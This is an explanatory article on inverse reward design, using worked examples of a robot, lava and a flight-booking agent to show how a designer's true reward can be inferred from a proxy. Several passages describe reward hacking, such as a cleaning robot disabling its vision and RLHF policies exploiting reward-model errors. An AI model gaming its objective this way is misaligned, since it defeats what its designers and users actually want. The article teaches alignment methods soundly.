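# Inverse reward design: inferring what people want from the rewards and cues they give

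## Why a written reward should not be taken literally

Inverse reward design (IRD) is the problem of inferring what the designer of an AI system actually wanted, given the reward function they wrote for it and the setting they had in mind while writing. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) posed the problem for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent (a robot or a program) learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Reinforcement learning ordinarily treats the reward function as the definition of the task, but IRD treats it as evidence about the task, to be weighed with other actions that reveal what people want, such as demonstrating a job, correcting a robot's arm or pressing its off switch.

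### A robot, two kinds of ground and then a third

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the problem with an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to drive to a target. She expects it to encounter grass lawns and dirt paths, and she wants it to keep off the grass. The usual mathematical model for such a task is the Markov decision process. It has *states* (here, the grid cell the robot occupies), *actions* (a move north, south, east or west) and *dynamics*, the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. Following a policy produces a *trajectory*, one complete sequence of states and actions, and the *reward function* assigns that trajectory a score.

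Nobody can score every possible trajectory by hand, so designers score a few measured properties, the *features*, and add up. Write φ(ξ) for the list of feature values of a trajectory ξ, and w for a list of weights. A linear reward is then

r(ξ) = w · φ(ξ)

which means each feature times its weight, summed. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, give the usual reasons for the linear form: it keeps the computation feasible, people can read it, and the features themselves can absorb any nonlinearity. The form has a price, though. A property of the world that no feature measures cannot change the score at all.

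In one of their experiments, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a reward of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. This example applies those weights to two simple maps, invented here for the arithmetic, with the target exactly eight moves away. On the map Alice has in mind, the robot can stay on dirt all the way or cut across two cells of grass. On the map where the robot ends up, every route crosses a strip two cells wide, part grass and part lava. Alice never thought of lava, so her reward gives it no weight. If asked, she would have said something like −10 per cell.

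| Route | Where it exists | Score by the reward Alice wrote | Score by what Alice wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 dirt, target | Alice's map | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 5 dirt, 2 grass, target | both maps | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 dirt, 2 lava, target | new map | 1.5 | −18.5 |

On Alice's map her reward works perfectly well, and the robot stays on the dirt. On the new map it drives into the lava, because 1.5 beats 1.1. Better optimisation is no help here; a better optimiser just finds the lava route sooner. *Regret* measures the damage. It is the true reward of the best available behaviour minus the true reward of what the robot did, in this case 1.1 − (−18.5) = 19.6. (In the original story the lava gets an arbitrary score instead of zero, because a terrain classifier built for grass and dirt outputs a meaningless label for it. The robot may drive in all the same.)

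### Proxy and true reward

The function Alice wrote down is the *proxy reward*. The *true reward* is the function that scores behaviour as she would want. She knows it only implicitly. She could say whether she liked a given route, but she could not write out in advance her judgement of every route on every map. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that the true reward is too complex to codify exactly.

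*The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a coffee-making robot. The robot's owner writes a metric that ranks drinks mainly by taste, cost and caffeine, and tests it on a list of legal suppliers. The robot later comes across a black market in beans from environmentally destructive producers. The beans are cheap, and nothing in the metric counts against them. Hadfield-Menell argues that progress in AI makes such gaps more harmful, because more capable systems exploit them more effectively and people use those systems where more is at stake.

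*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two ways a written objective can go wrong. A *negative side effect* occurs when the objective covers one task and ignores the rest of the environment, so nothing else affects the reward. For example, a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room knocks over a vase in its path. Alice's omission of lava is the same kind of mistake. *Reward hacking* occurs when an easy solution formally maximises the objective but defeats its purpose. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess could disable its own vision, because the designer chose the right thing to measure but measured it badly.

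The term "reward hacking" has since taken on a broader meaning. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) apply it to any case in which optimisation drives the proxy up while true performance falls, which would include the vase and the lava. This section uses the older, narrower sense because it distinguishes the two mistakes.

### The reward design problem and its inverse

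Inverting reward design requires a definition of reward design. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) gives one with evolution in mind. The definition involves an agent, a set of reward functions it could be given, a distribution of environments, and a fitness function that scores the agent's whole history. The optimal reward function is the one that yields the highest expected fitness when the agent learns from it.

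The reward function that earns an agent the most fitness is often not the fitness function itself. Singh and colleagues simulated an animal on a six-by-six grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The animal gains a point of fitness for every step on which it is not hungry. It cannot eat while thirsty, and after a drink its thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. Drinking earns no fitness, but of the 3,240 reward functions they tried, every one that beat the best hunger-only reward also penalised thirst. Performance peaked at a penalty of 0.04 and fell on either side. An agent with a limited lifetime in which to learn can do better with a reward that steers it towards water than with one that only restates the goal. So even a designer who makes no mistakes may have good reason to write a reward that differs from the goal.

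Hadfield-Menell and colleagues keep this set-up but move the limitation from the agent to the designer, who makes mistakes. Their reward design problem has four parts: the true reward r\*; the training environment M̃, meaning states, actions and dynamics without any reward; a set of proxy rewards to choose from; and a model of the agent, π(ξ | r̃, M̃), which gives the probability of each trajectory ξ when the agent optimises the proxy r̃ in M̃. The designer's task is to

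choose r̃ to maximise E[r\*(ξ)], where ξ comes from π(ξ | r̃, M̃).

In words: pick a reward so that an agent optimising it does well by the true reward. The environment in which the robot will eventually work appears nowhere in this problem. (The formulation is still in use. *RDA* (2026), on agents that design rewards automatically, builds on Singh and colleagues and replaces the true reward with a score for how well behaviour matches an instruction in text or video.)

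In the inverse problem, r̃ is known and r\* is not. The task is to infer how probable each of a set of candidate true rewards is, given the proxy, the training environment and the agent model. The inference assumes that designers tend to write proxies that lead to high true reward *in the training environment*. The restriction to that environment matters because a reward that punishes lava and a reward that ignores it produce identical behaviour on Alice's map, which has no lava. The fact that she wrote the second is therefore no reason to think she didn't mean the first. Her −0.2 for grass is informative, because the map had grass and the number changed what the robot did.

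Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare interpreting a written reward to how people interpret speech. On hearing "some of the apples are red", most listeners conclude that not all of them are. The sentence does not entail this, but listeners infer it by considering what else the speaker could have said. A speaker who meant "all" would have said "all". In IRD, the designer is the speaker, and the training environment is the context of the remark.

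### Weighing evidence about a reward

Bayes' rule turns this sort of interpretation into arithmetic. Call any signal from a person that carries information about the true reward a *cue*. Then

P(r | cue) = P(cue | r) × P(r) / P(cue).

The prior, P(r), is the probability of a candidate reward r before the cue arrives. The likelihood, P(cue | r), is the probability that a person whose true reward is r would give that cue. Multiplying the two and dividing by P(cue), so that the probabilities of all the candidates add up to one, gives the *posterior*, the probability of r given the cue.

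The likelihood requires a model of how people choose, and the field's standard one is the Boltzmann rule. As Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it, a person facing a set of options picks option c with probability proportional to exp(β × r(c)), where r(c) is the value of the option. The *rationality parameter* β expresses how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best option becomes nearly certain. With only two options, A and B, the rule reduces to

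P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (r(A) − r(B)))).

Suppose Alice looks at the first two routes in the table and points to the one she likes better. The dirt route scores 1.7 and the grass route 1.1, a difference of 0.6. With β = 1, she points to the dirt route with probability 1 / (1 + e^−0.6), or about 65%. With β = 5, the probability is about 95%.

The robot can also work backwards from Alice's gesture to her reward. Suppose it considers two grass weights, −0.2 and +0.4, equally likely at first. If the weight were +0.4, the grass route would score 2.3 and Alice would point to dirt only 35% of the time (with β = 1). If it were −0.2, she would point to dirt 65% of the time. When she points to dirt, the posterior probability that she dislikes grass is therefore 0.65 × 0.5 / (0.65 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.5), or 65%. With β = 5 it would be 95%, so the conclusion depends heavily on how reliable one assumes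 Alice to be. Neither route touches lava, so her gesture is equally likely under every candidate lava weight, and the posterior over lava weights is the same as the prior.

Jeon and colleagues derive this rule as the least committal distribution (the one with maximum entropy) for a person whose choices fall, on average, within a fixed margin of the best. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, derives it from axioms, chiefly the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that the relative odds of two options not depend on which other options are available. Pitis notes that this axiom fails when options resemble one another. For example, if Alice is offered a second dirt route almost identical to the first, the rule with β = 1 lowers the probability that she picks grass from 35% to about 22%, even though her choice is essentially the same. Pitis also offers the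 axioms as a standard for how an artificial agent *should* choose, so the derivation does not directly support the rule as a description of people.

### Demonstrations and other cues

IRD is related to an older method, *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), which infers a reward function from demonstrated behaviour. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which finds good behaviour for a given reward. In the Bayesian version of IRL, a person drives the robot to the target a few times, and the algorithm calculates how probable those trajectories would be under each candidate reward if the driver were choosing by the Boltzmann rule. Jeon and colleagues describe a demonstration as an implicit choice among all the trajectories the person could have driven, which is why a single demonstration can rule out more candidates than a single comparison. Hadfield-Menell cautions that all such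 inference needs some assumption about how goals produce behaviour. Enough data will reveal an environment's dynamics, but no amount will reveal a person's goal without such an assumption. Unlike IRL, IRD starts from a reward function and has to work out the behaviour that the designer expected from it.

Jeon and colleagues use one framework for written rewards, comparisons, demonstrations, physical corrections, spoken instructions and the off switch. "Inverse-cue learning" has no settled technical definition, and here it means inferring an objective from any cue. Inverse Q-learning, which sounds the same, is a named family of algorithms.

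### What people do at present

Most working systems instead come out of an *engineered pipeline*, a hand-built sequence of steps that produces a single reward function, which the agent optimises as if it were correct. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) traces proxy rewards to two sources, hand-crafted objectives and learning from human preferences, and each has its own pipeline.

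People who design rewards by hand usually write a reward, train an agent on it, inspect the behaviour, revise the reward and train again. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92% said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. Shi and Knox still describe this as common practice in 2026, though they base this on work from 2023.

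Booth and colleagues also studied how people write rewards. They gave 30 participants an hour with a version of the hungry-and-thirsty grid, in which a reward function is four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. When food and water lay in adjacent corners, 83% of the submitted rewards led to the right behaviour, compared with 47% when they lay in opposite corners. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty and 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, with penalties for the two thirsty states. These numbers rank the four states sensibly, but reward accumulates, so the best policy under them is to stand at the water and drink for ever. The participants were mostly graduate students and the task was a toy, so we can't assume the 47% rate applies in industry. Still, a reward that is right in one layout and wrong in another is the kind of error IRD presupposes,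 and Booth and colleagues cite their result as support for it.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is a standard way to train large language models using learned preferences. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example responses. Then people compare pairs of the model's responses, and developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict which response people prefer. The Bradley–Terry model, which links the reward model's scores to the comparisons, is the two-option Boltzmann rule with β = 1. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano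 and colleagues ran comparison, reward fitting and policy training at the same time, in a continuous loop. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers of production systems also usually repeat the stages, revising the preference data and reward models as they go.

RLHF also infers a reward from a cue, but it differs from the inverse methods in how it handles uncertainty. Standard reward-model training keeps the one function that best fits the comparisons and discards others that would have fitted about as well. The drift penalty limits how far the language model can exploit errors in that function, but it does not show where the errors are. A reward model can have low error on its data, just as Alice's reward had none on her own map, and still produce a policy with large regret, mainly because optimisation shifts the policy towards behaviour that the data hardly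 covered (Fluri, Lang and Abate, 2024, *The Perils Of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*).

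## Computing what the designer probably wanted

Inverse reward design (IRD) estimates the probability that each reward function in a set of candidates is the one the designer wanted, whereas training a reward model produces a single function. IRD computes these probabilities by applying Bayes' rule to the reward the designer wrote, using a model of how designers choose what to write.

(The abbreviation has a second meaning. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) uses "IRD" for *iterative* reward design, which is the trial-and-error practice of the previous section, often with the help of a language model. It involves no inference about a hidden true reward.)

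### The model of the designer

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define an IRD problem by taking the reward design problem from the previous section, replacing the true reward with a space of possible rewards, and adding the proxy reward that the designer wrote. The solution is a posterior over that space.

The likelihood assumes that a proxy is likely to the extent that it leads to behaviour in the training environment M̃ that is good according to the true reward. Turning this assumption into a formula takes three steps, in which w̃ denotes the weights of the proxy and w the weights of a candidate true reward.

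1. Run the agent model on the proxy in the training environment, and record the average feature values of the trajectories it produces. Call this list φ̃.
2. Score those averages with the candidate weights. Since rewards are linear, w · φ̃ is exactly the true reward the designer could expect from this proxy if w were what she wanted.
3. Put that score through the Boltzmann rule, with the available proxies as the options.

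The result is the likelihood:

P(w̃ | w, M̃) = exp(β w · φ̃) / Z̃(w)

Z̃(w) is the sum of exp(β w · φ̃′) over every proxy w̃′ that the designer could have written, where φ̃′ is the list of average features which that proxy produces. Bayes' rule then gives

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w, M̃) × P(w).

Step 1 implicitly uses a second Boltzmann rule. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the designer expects a good but imperfect robot, which follows each trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of that trajectory's proxy reward. If Alice's map from the previous section had only the dirt route (1.7 by her proxy) and the grass route (1.1), such a robot would take the dirt route about 65% of the time, so φ̃ would be one target, 6.3 cells of dirt and 0.7 of grass. If Alice multiplied all her weights by ten, the robot would take the dirt route more than 99% of the time. *Simplifying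 Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) keeps the same model of the designer but has the robot follow a trajectory with the highest proxy reward, so multiplying the weights by ten makes no difference.

Under either assumption, the proxy affects the calculation only through φ̃, so two proxies that produce the same average behaviour in training lead to the same posterior, even if their numbers are very different. This is reasonable because Alice chose the numbers only to get the behaviour, and she stopped adjusting them when the behaviour looked right.

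*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with an agent that books flights. Alice, who designs its reward, wants cheap flights but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She starts with a weight of −1 per dollar, and the agent picks a $6 flight with a stop. She adds −5 per stop, the agent picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted, and she stops there. She never thought about overnight flights because the agent never wrongly chose one. Her final reward gives them a weight of zero, and the next time the agent shops, it buys a cheap overnight ticket. According to Mindermann and colleagues, her reward shows only that the nonstop flight was the best one in the training list. A human assistant who knew only that she dislikes layovers couldn't guess her view of overnight flights either.

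### A worked example with three candidates

This example works through the calculation for Alice's robot, using invented numbers. There are three candidates for what she wants. Under A, lava is harmless. Under B, lava is harmful. Under C, she likes grass. Each has a prior probability of one third, and β = 1. The training map has a dirt route and a grass route but no lava. Alice can write one of two proxies. The first makes the robot always take the dirt route, and the second makes it always take the grass route. She writes the first.

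| Candidate | Value of dirt route | Value of grass route | Likelihood of Alice's proxy | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: lava harmless | 8 | 5 | 0.953 | 0.47 |
| B: lava costly | 8 | 5 | 0.953 | 0.47 |
| C: grass liked | 6 | 8 | 0.119 | 0.06 |

The likelihood is e⁸ / (e⁸ + e⁵), or 0.953, for A and e⁶ / (e⁶ + e⁸), or 0.119, for C. The priors are equal, so each posterior is the corresponding likelihood divided by the sum of all three likelihoods, 2.025.

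The robot has learned a good deal about grass. It has not ruled out C, because a designer with β = 1 makes mistakes, and one who likes grass would write the wrong proxy about one time in eight. The robot has learned nothing about lava, because no training route touches it. A and B therefore assign the same value to everything Alice could have made the robot do, and any proxy she writes is equally likely under both. Ten more proxies for the same map would not help, and neither would a larger β. As β grows, the probability of C approaches zero and the probabilities of A and B each approach one half.

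The same thing happens with features that always occur together in training. Suppose the robot has two grass sensors that give the same reading on every cell of Alice's map. A weight of −0.2 on the first sensor, −0.2 on the second, or −0.1 on each would produce the same behaviour. The posterior therefore determines the combined weight but leaves open which sensor to rely on when their readings differ.

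An even split between A and B is the correct conclusion from the evidence, and it is more useful than Alice's literal zero, because a robot that knows it is ignorant about lava can do something about it. (In their experiments, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot plan for the worst of the plausible candidates.)

### Why the sum runs over proxies

The calculation contains two easily confused normalising constants. The outer one is P(cue) from Bayes' rule, which sums over candidate *true* rewards and makes the posterior add up to one. The inner one, Z̃(w), sums over the *proxies* Alice could have written and makes the likelihood add up to one for each candidate. One conference reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at first thought the sum over proxies should have been a sum over true rewards, and suspected that the core idea was confused. The reviewer raised the score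 after the authors clarified the section.

Without the inner constant, Z̃, the inference would go badly wrong. Suppose there is a fourth candidate, D, under which both routes are worth 20 to Alice. Without Z̃, D would get a weight of e²⁰, compared with e⁸ for A, and the robot would be virtually certain of D. With Z̃, D gets a likelihood of one half, because a person who likes both routes equally has no reason to prefer one proxy to the other. With four equal priors, D's posterior is about 20%, compared with 38% each for A and B. The constant measures how well Alice could have done with the other proxies, and her choice is evidence only relative to them.

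This comparison also makes IRD require a lot of computation. Each term of Z̃ contains the behaviour that some proxy would have produced, and finding that behaviour means solving a planning problem. If the weights can take any real values, there are infinitely many proxies, each with its own planning problem.

Statisticians have met this structure elsewhere. The usual way to handle a posterior with an unknown constant is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves through the candidates by comparing the current one with a proposed alternative at each step. The outer constant cancels because it is the same for both, but the inner one remains because it differs between candidates. *MCMC for doubly-intractable distributions* (Murray, Ghahramani and MacKay, 2006) calls such problems doubly intractable because an exact answer would take infinitely many steps, each containing an infeasible computation.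 The paper also introduces an algorithm that draws an imaginary observation from the proposed candidate at each step, which makes the unknown constants cancel. For IRD, each draw would mean simulating a designer who chooses among all possible proxies, which would take repeated planning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead use cruder approximations.

This takes less computation than it first appears to, because planning depends on the proxy and not on the candidate true reward. Mindermann and colleagues plan once for each proxy, store a sample of the resulting trajectories, and reuse them to score every candidate. Summing over true rewards for the outer constant needs no further planning. To compute the posterior exactly, though, with every candidate also available as a proxy, they had to cut their set of candidates from a million to 10,000. That left 10,000 plans to compute and a hundred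 million pairs of proxy and candidate to score.

### Two approximations

The first approximation replaces the full set of proxies with a random sample. The robot plans once for each sampled proxy and adds up the resulting exponentials. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that it helped to add a term for the behaviour that optimises the candidate w itself. Hadfield-Menell later suggested that this helps because the largest term dominates a sum of exponentials, and no behaviour scores better under w than the one that optimises w. This one term is therefore often a fair approximation to the whole sum.

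The example with Alice shows what can go wrong otherwise. Suppose the sample contains a single proxy, and it happens to produce the dirt route. Under every candidate, Alice's proxy then looks as good as the only alternative, all three likelihoods are equal, and the robot learns nothing about grass. Adding each candidate's own best behaviour brings the grass route back into the sum for C, and C's posterior falls from a third to 11%. The exact answer is 6%. The extra term costs one more planning problem per candidate. (Anyone implementing this should take the formula from Hadfield-Menell's dissertation, because the version in the 2017 paper leaves out the exponential on the extra term.)

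The second approximation stops summing over proxies and sums over trajectories. It borrows its constant from a well-known form of inverse reinforcement learning. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modelled a demonstrator who produces each trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, normalised over all the trajectories that are possible. With that constant, the posterior becomes

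P̂(w | w̃) ∝ [exp(w · φ̃) / Σ exp(w · φ(ξ))]^β × P(w),

where the sum runs over every trajectory ξ in the training environment.

If the proxy leads to one particular trajectory, the expression in brackets in this formula is the probability that the demonstrator in Ziebart and colleagues' model would have shown it. Raising that probability to the power β gives the probability of β independent demonstrations of the trajectory. So the robot solves the training environment with the proxy, records the average features of its own behaviour, and runs ordinary IRL as if a person had given it β demonstrations with those features. The more it trusts Alice as a reward designer, the more demonstrations it assumes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not find it surprising that this works as an approximation, since IRD treats a proxy as a statement about what behaviour is good in the training environment.

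In the small example, with one proxy for each route, the two constants agree exactly at β = 1. At β = 2, C's posterior is 0.9% under the original formula and 0.8% under the pretended demonstrations. The constants differ in two situations.

One case where the original formula and the trajectory version differ is when several proxies produce the same behaviour. Suppose Alice could have written two proxies that lead to the dirt route and only one that leads to the grass route. Under the original formula, C's posterior rises from 6% to 10%, although the robot's options on the map haven't changed. The trajectory version doesn't count proxies, so its answer stays the same. It does count routes, though, so adding a second, nearly identical dirt route to the map would change its answer. Pitis identified this problem with similar options in the Boltzmann rule itself.

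The other situation is a very large β. A candidate that doubles every value in A, making the routes worth 16 and 10, ranks them the same way. In the original formula, once β is large, both candidates give Alice's proxy a likelihood of almost one, and raising β further changes almost nothing. With pretended demonstrations, raising β keeps adding demonstrations. At β = 50, the doubled version comes out ten times as probable as A, because under it the imaginary demonstrator is less likely to choose the worse route each time. Alice gave no evidence for this difference, which comes from treating one act of reward writing as fifty acts of driving.

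Hadfield-Menell argues that even if a proxy amounts to a set of demonstrations, asking for real ones instead is harder than it sounds for many machines. Nobody can demonstrate a task on a robot arm with seven joints by controlling each motor. In practice, people give the arm waypoints, and a controller finds the movements between them. He regards these waypoints as already a proxy objective that changes over time. A person driving a robot by hand can also show it behaviour that no candidate reward would favour, which the robot cannot interpret. By contrast, behaviour produced by optimising a proxy is by construction the best behaviour for at least one reward.

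### What the paper proves

The 2017 paper's one formal result, Proposition 1, is that adding the same list of numbers φ₀ to the features of every trajectory in the training environment does not change the posterior. This holds for both the original formula and the version with pretended demonstrations.

Adding φ₀ to the features of every trajectory changes all their rewards by the same amount, so the best trajectory is still the best. The agent therefore behaves as before, and φ̃ becomes φ̃ + φ₀. This multiplies the numerator of the likelihood and every term in the denominator by exp(β w · φ₀), so the factor cancels. In the trajectory version, each term of the sum is multiplied by exp(w · φ₀), and the power β outside the brackets turns this factor into exp(β w · φ₀), which again cancels.

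Suppose every route on Alice's map began with the same three cells of grass. Both routes would have a higher value under candidate C and a lower value under A, but the differences between routes would stay at 3 for A and −2 for C, so the posterior would still be the one in the table. The robot should not take unavoidable grass as a sign that Alice likes grass or doesn't mind it. Candidate D fails for the same reason, since a reward does not become more probable by making everything better.

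This checks only that the method ignores something it should ignore. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove no bound on how far either approximation can be from the exact posterior, on how much probability the true reward will receive, or on how much true reward a robot might lose by acting on the result. The evidence that IRD helps a robot comes from experiments in small grid worlds with lava.

### What the user has to supply

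Anyone who wants to run this calculation has to settle several things that Alice's proxy cannot settle for them.

The prior matters most where IRD is meant to help, because for anything missing from the training environment the posterior is just the prior, rescaled. In the example, A and B began and ended with equal probability. If the robot had started with 80% on A and 10% each on B and C, it would have finished with about 88% on A and 11% on B, still a ratio of eight to one. If the prior treats unfamiliar terrain as harmless, the robot will confidently enter the lava. The conference reviewer who had trouble with the constants also asked what to do about the prior, while granting that there would be no universal answer. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which lists IRD among earlier remedies, avoids the question by training a policy against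 a set of plausible rewards without assigning them probabilities. The set contains the rewards that are sufficiently correlated with the true one. The user still has to decide how much correlation is sufficient, which is a similar judgement to choosing a prior.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use linear rewards, and warn that IRD cannot be expected to work unless the prior puts some weight on a reasonable approximation to the true reward. More evidence can't make up for a set of candidates that lacks one. Their example is a robot that sees terrain as red, green and blue values. If we treat the brown of dirt as a blend of lava red and grass green, any linear reward must score dirt somewhere between lava and grass. Alice wants dirt to score above both, so her true reward isn't among the candidates, and the posterior will put all its probability on wrong rewards. The remedy is a richer class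 of candidates, which Mindermann and colleagues point out need not have the same form as the proxies. Alice can keep writing simple linear rewards while the robot considers complicated ones, because the inference uses only the behaviour her reward produces. The method requires only a prior over the candidates and a feasible way to approximate the posterior.

The posterior also depends on β, the assumed skill of the designer. In the example, C has a posterior of 28% when β = 0.1, 6% when β = 1 and about 1% when β = 2. In the limit of a perfect designer, the probabilities become hard constraints, as Jeon and colleagues note for choices in general. The robot then rules out every candidate under which some other proxy would have done better, so a single mistake by Alice would eliminate the true reward. The meaning of β depends on the scale of the reward, because the two are always multiplied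 together. Doubling β has the same effect on the likelihood as doubling all the candidate weights, so choosing a prior on the size of the weights partly sets β.

Finally, the agent model determines which features of the proxy count as evidence. Hadfield-Menell notes that any mapping from rewards to behaviour can in principle serve as this model. The model should describe the robot that the designer had in mind. Suppose Alice penalises grass by 5 per cell when 0.2 would have been enough to keep a precise robot on the path. If she expected a precise robot, both penalties produce the same route, so choosing the larger one is not evidence that she minds more about grass. If she expected a clumsy robot that sometimes slips sideways, the larger penalty would send it on a wide detour around the lawn, so choosing it is evidence that she minds about grass a great deal. Planning with the agent model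 is also the bottleneck of the inference, and in 2017 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues hoped that agent models that plan only approximately would allow it to scale.

The Boltzmann rule itself is a further assumption. It treats a designer's errors as independent slips, and real designers make systematic ones.

### A reward as a remark

Linguists have a model of inferences like the one from "some of the apples are red", and it makes the previous section's comparison exact because it has the same structure as inverse reward design. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) explains the model with three objects: a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. A speaker wants to pick out one of them and may use only one word.

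Suppose she says "blue". A *literal listener* knows only what words mean, so he gives the blue square and the blue circle a probability of one half each. The model's *speaker* chooses words by predicting how the literal listener will interpret them. If she means the circle, "circle" identifies it with certainty and "blue" only half the time, so (with a rationality parameter of 1) she says "circle" two times in three and "blue" one time in three. If she means the blue square, no single word identifies it, and she is equally likely to say "blue" or "square". A *pragmatic listener* reasons about this speaker. He knows she would probably have said "circle" if she meant the circle, so when he hears "blue" he favors the square. He weighs one half for the square against one third for the circle, which gives the square a probability of 0.6.

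In IRD, the literal listener is the robot that optimises the proxy as written, and the designer chooses a proxy by predicting what that robot will do with it. The pragmatic listener is the robot that infers a posterior over the true reward, and Z̃ covers the other proxies the designer might have chosen.

Unlike the speaker in the linguistic model, who wants the listener to form the right belief, the designer wants the robot to behave the right way in the training environment. The speaker would have a reason to mention lava even where there wasn't any, but a designer who only wants good driving on a map of grass and dirt has no such reason, so her silence about lava carries no information.

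*Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) combines the two models. In it, an expert teaches someone to gather mushrooms, choosing her words to maximise the value of what the learner then picks. Her *horizon* is the number of patches she has in mind, which may be only the one in front of them or may include patches the learner will visit alone. When the learner knows the horizon, interpreting her words is the same problem as IRD. In simulations with nine kinds of mushroom, learners who reasoned pragmatically gathered better mushrooms in later patches than literal learners did, and the gain was largest when the expert had considered only the current patch.

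The gain depended on the learner knowing the speaker's horizon. When the speaker was thinking of one patch and the learner assumed she was thinking of many, the learner read too much into her words and did worse than a literal listener. *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022) describes the same trade-off, in which assuming a short horizon leads to conservative generalisation and assuming a long one risks overfitting. The simulations included no human speakers, so they show what follows from the model but not how people actually talk.

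In IRD the training environment corresponds to the horizon, and a mistake about it can badly mislead the robot. Suppose the robot wrongly believes that Alice had the previous section's lava map in mind when she wrote her proxy, which sends the robot through the lava on that map. If lava were harmless, the lava route would be worth 1.5 and the grass route 1.1, and she would write such a proxy about 60% of the time. If each lava cell lowered her reward by 10, the lava route would be worth −18.5, and she would write such a proxy about three times in a billion. The robot would conclude that Alice had considered lava and did not mind it. Sumers and colleagues address this problem by having the listener infer the horizon together with the reward. Their listener then drew more cautious conclusions and avoided the penalty for assuming too much. A robot could likewise infer Alice's training map together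 with her reward.

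## Choosing actions while the true reward is uncertain

After computing a posterior over Alice's true reward, the robot still has to decide where to drive. In the worked example, three candidates remained: lava is harmless (A), lava is harmful (B), or Alice likes grass (C). Suppose the robot is now on a map where a shortcut to the target crosses lava and a longer detour avoids it. The route values are invented, as before.

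| Candidate | Posterior | Value of lava shortcut | Value of detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: lava harmless | 0.47 | 9 | 7 |
| B: lava costly | 0.47 | 6 | 7 |
| C: grass liked | 0.06 | 9 | 7 |
| Mean | | 7.59 | 7 |
| Worst case | | 6 | 7 |

### Planning with the mean

The standard rule is to maximise expected reward. For each route, the robot multiplies the route's value under each candidate reward by that candidate's probability, then adds up the results. It takes the route with the highest total, which here is the shortcut, at 7.59 against 7.

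With linear rewards, the average of the candidates' scores for a route equals the score under their average weights:

E[w · φ(ξ)] = E[w] · φ(ξ)

The robot therefore acts exactly as if Alice had written down the average weights and meant them literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues object that this ignores the uncertainty they computed. The robot would act the same way if it were certain that the shortcut was worth 7.59.

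The objection is slightly too strong, because the average still reflects what the robot has inferred. If the shortcut were worth 4 under B instead of 6, its mean would drop to 6.65 and the robot would take the detour. In one study in Hadfield-Menell's dissertation, planning with the posterior mean also led to lower regret on new maps than optimising the reward as written. Each of the 30 participants had written a single reward for five other grid maps.

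A bigger problem is that the relative probabilities of A and B come entirely from the prior, which somebody had to make up. The shortcut has the higher mean reward whenever the probability of B is below two thirds, so the choice of prior determines whether the robot drives into the lava.

### Planning for the worst case

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot sample candidates from the posterior, find each route's lowest score under any sampled candidate, and take the route whose lowest score was highest. The shortcut's lowest score is 6, under B, and the detour scores 7 under every candidate, so the robot takes the detour. It would take the detour whether the probability of B was 47% or 5%, as long as B was in the sample.

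The size of the sample therefore controls how cautious the robot is. Hadfield-Menell relates the method to *Value-at-Risk*, a financial measure based on a low percentile of the possible outcomes. The worst of 19 random draws is, on average, at about the fifth percentile, and the worst of 99 is at about the first. In the example, a sample of five would miss B about 4% of the time. A candidate with a posterior probability of 1% would be missing from 37% of samples of a hundred, but when it appeared it would count as much as any other.

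### One worst case per route, or one per step

There are two ways to take the minimum. The robot can find the worst candidate for the route as a whole:

choose ξ to maximise minᵢ wᵢ · φ(ξ)

or it can find the worst candidate separately at each step and add up the results:

choose ξ to maximise Σₜ minᵢ wᵢ · φ(sₜ)

where sₜ is the state at step t. The per-step version is more conservative, because it can use a different candidate for every cell. It is also easier to compute. The robot can work out the minimum for each cell in advance, which gives an ordinary reward function that any planner can optimise. A whole-route minimum does not break down into scores for individual states, so the usual planning methods for Markov decision processes no longer apply. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point to linear programming as a way to solve it.

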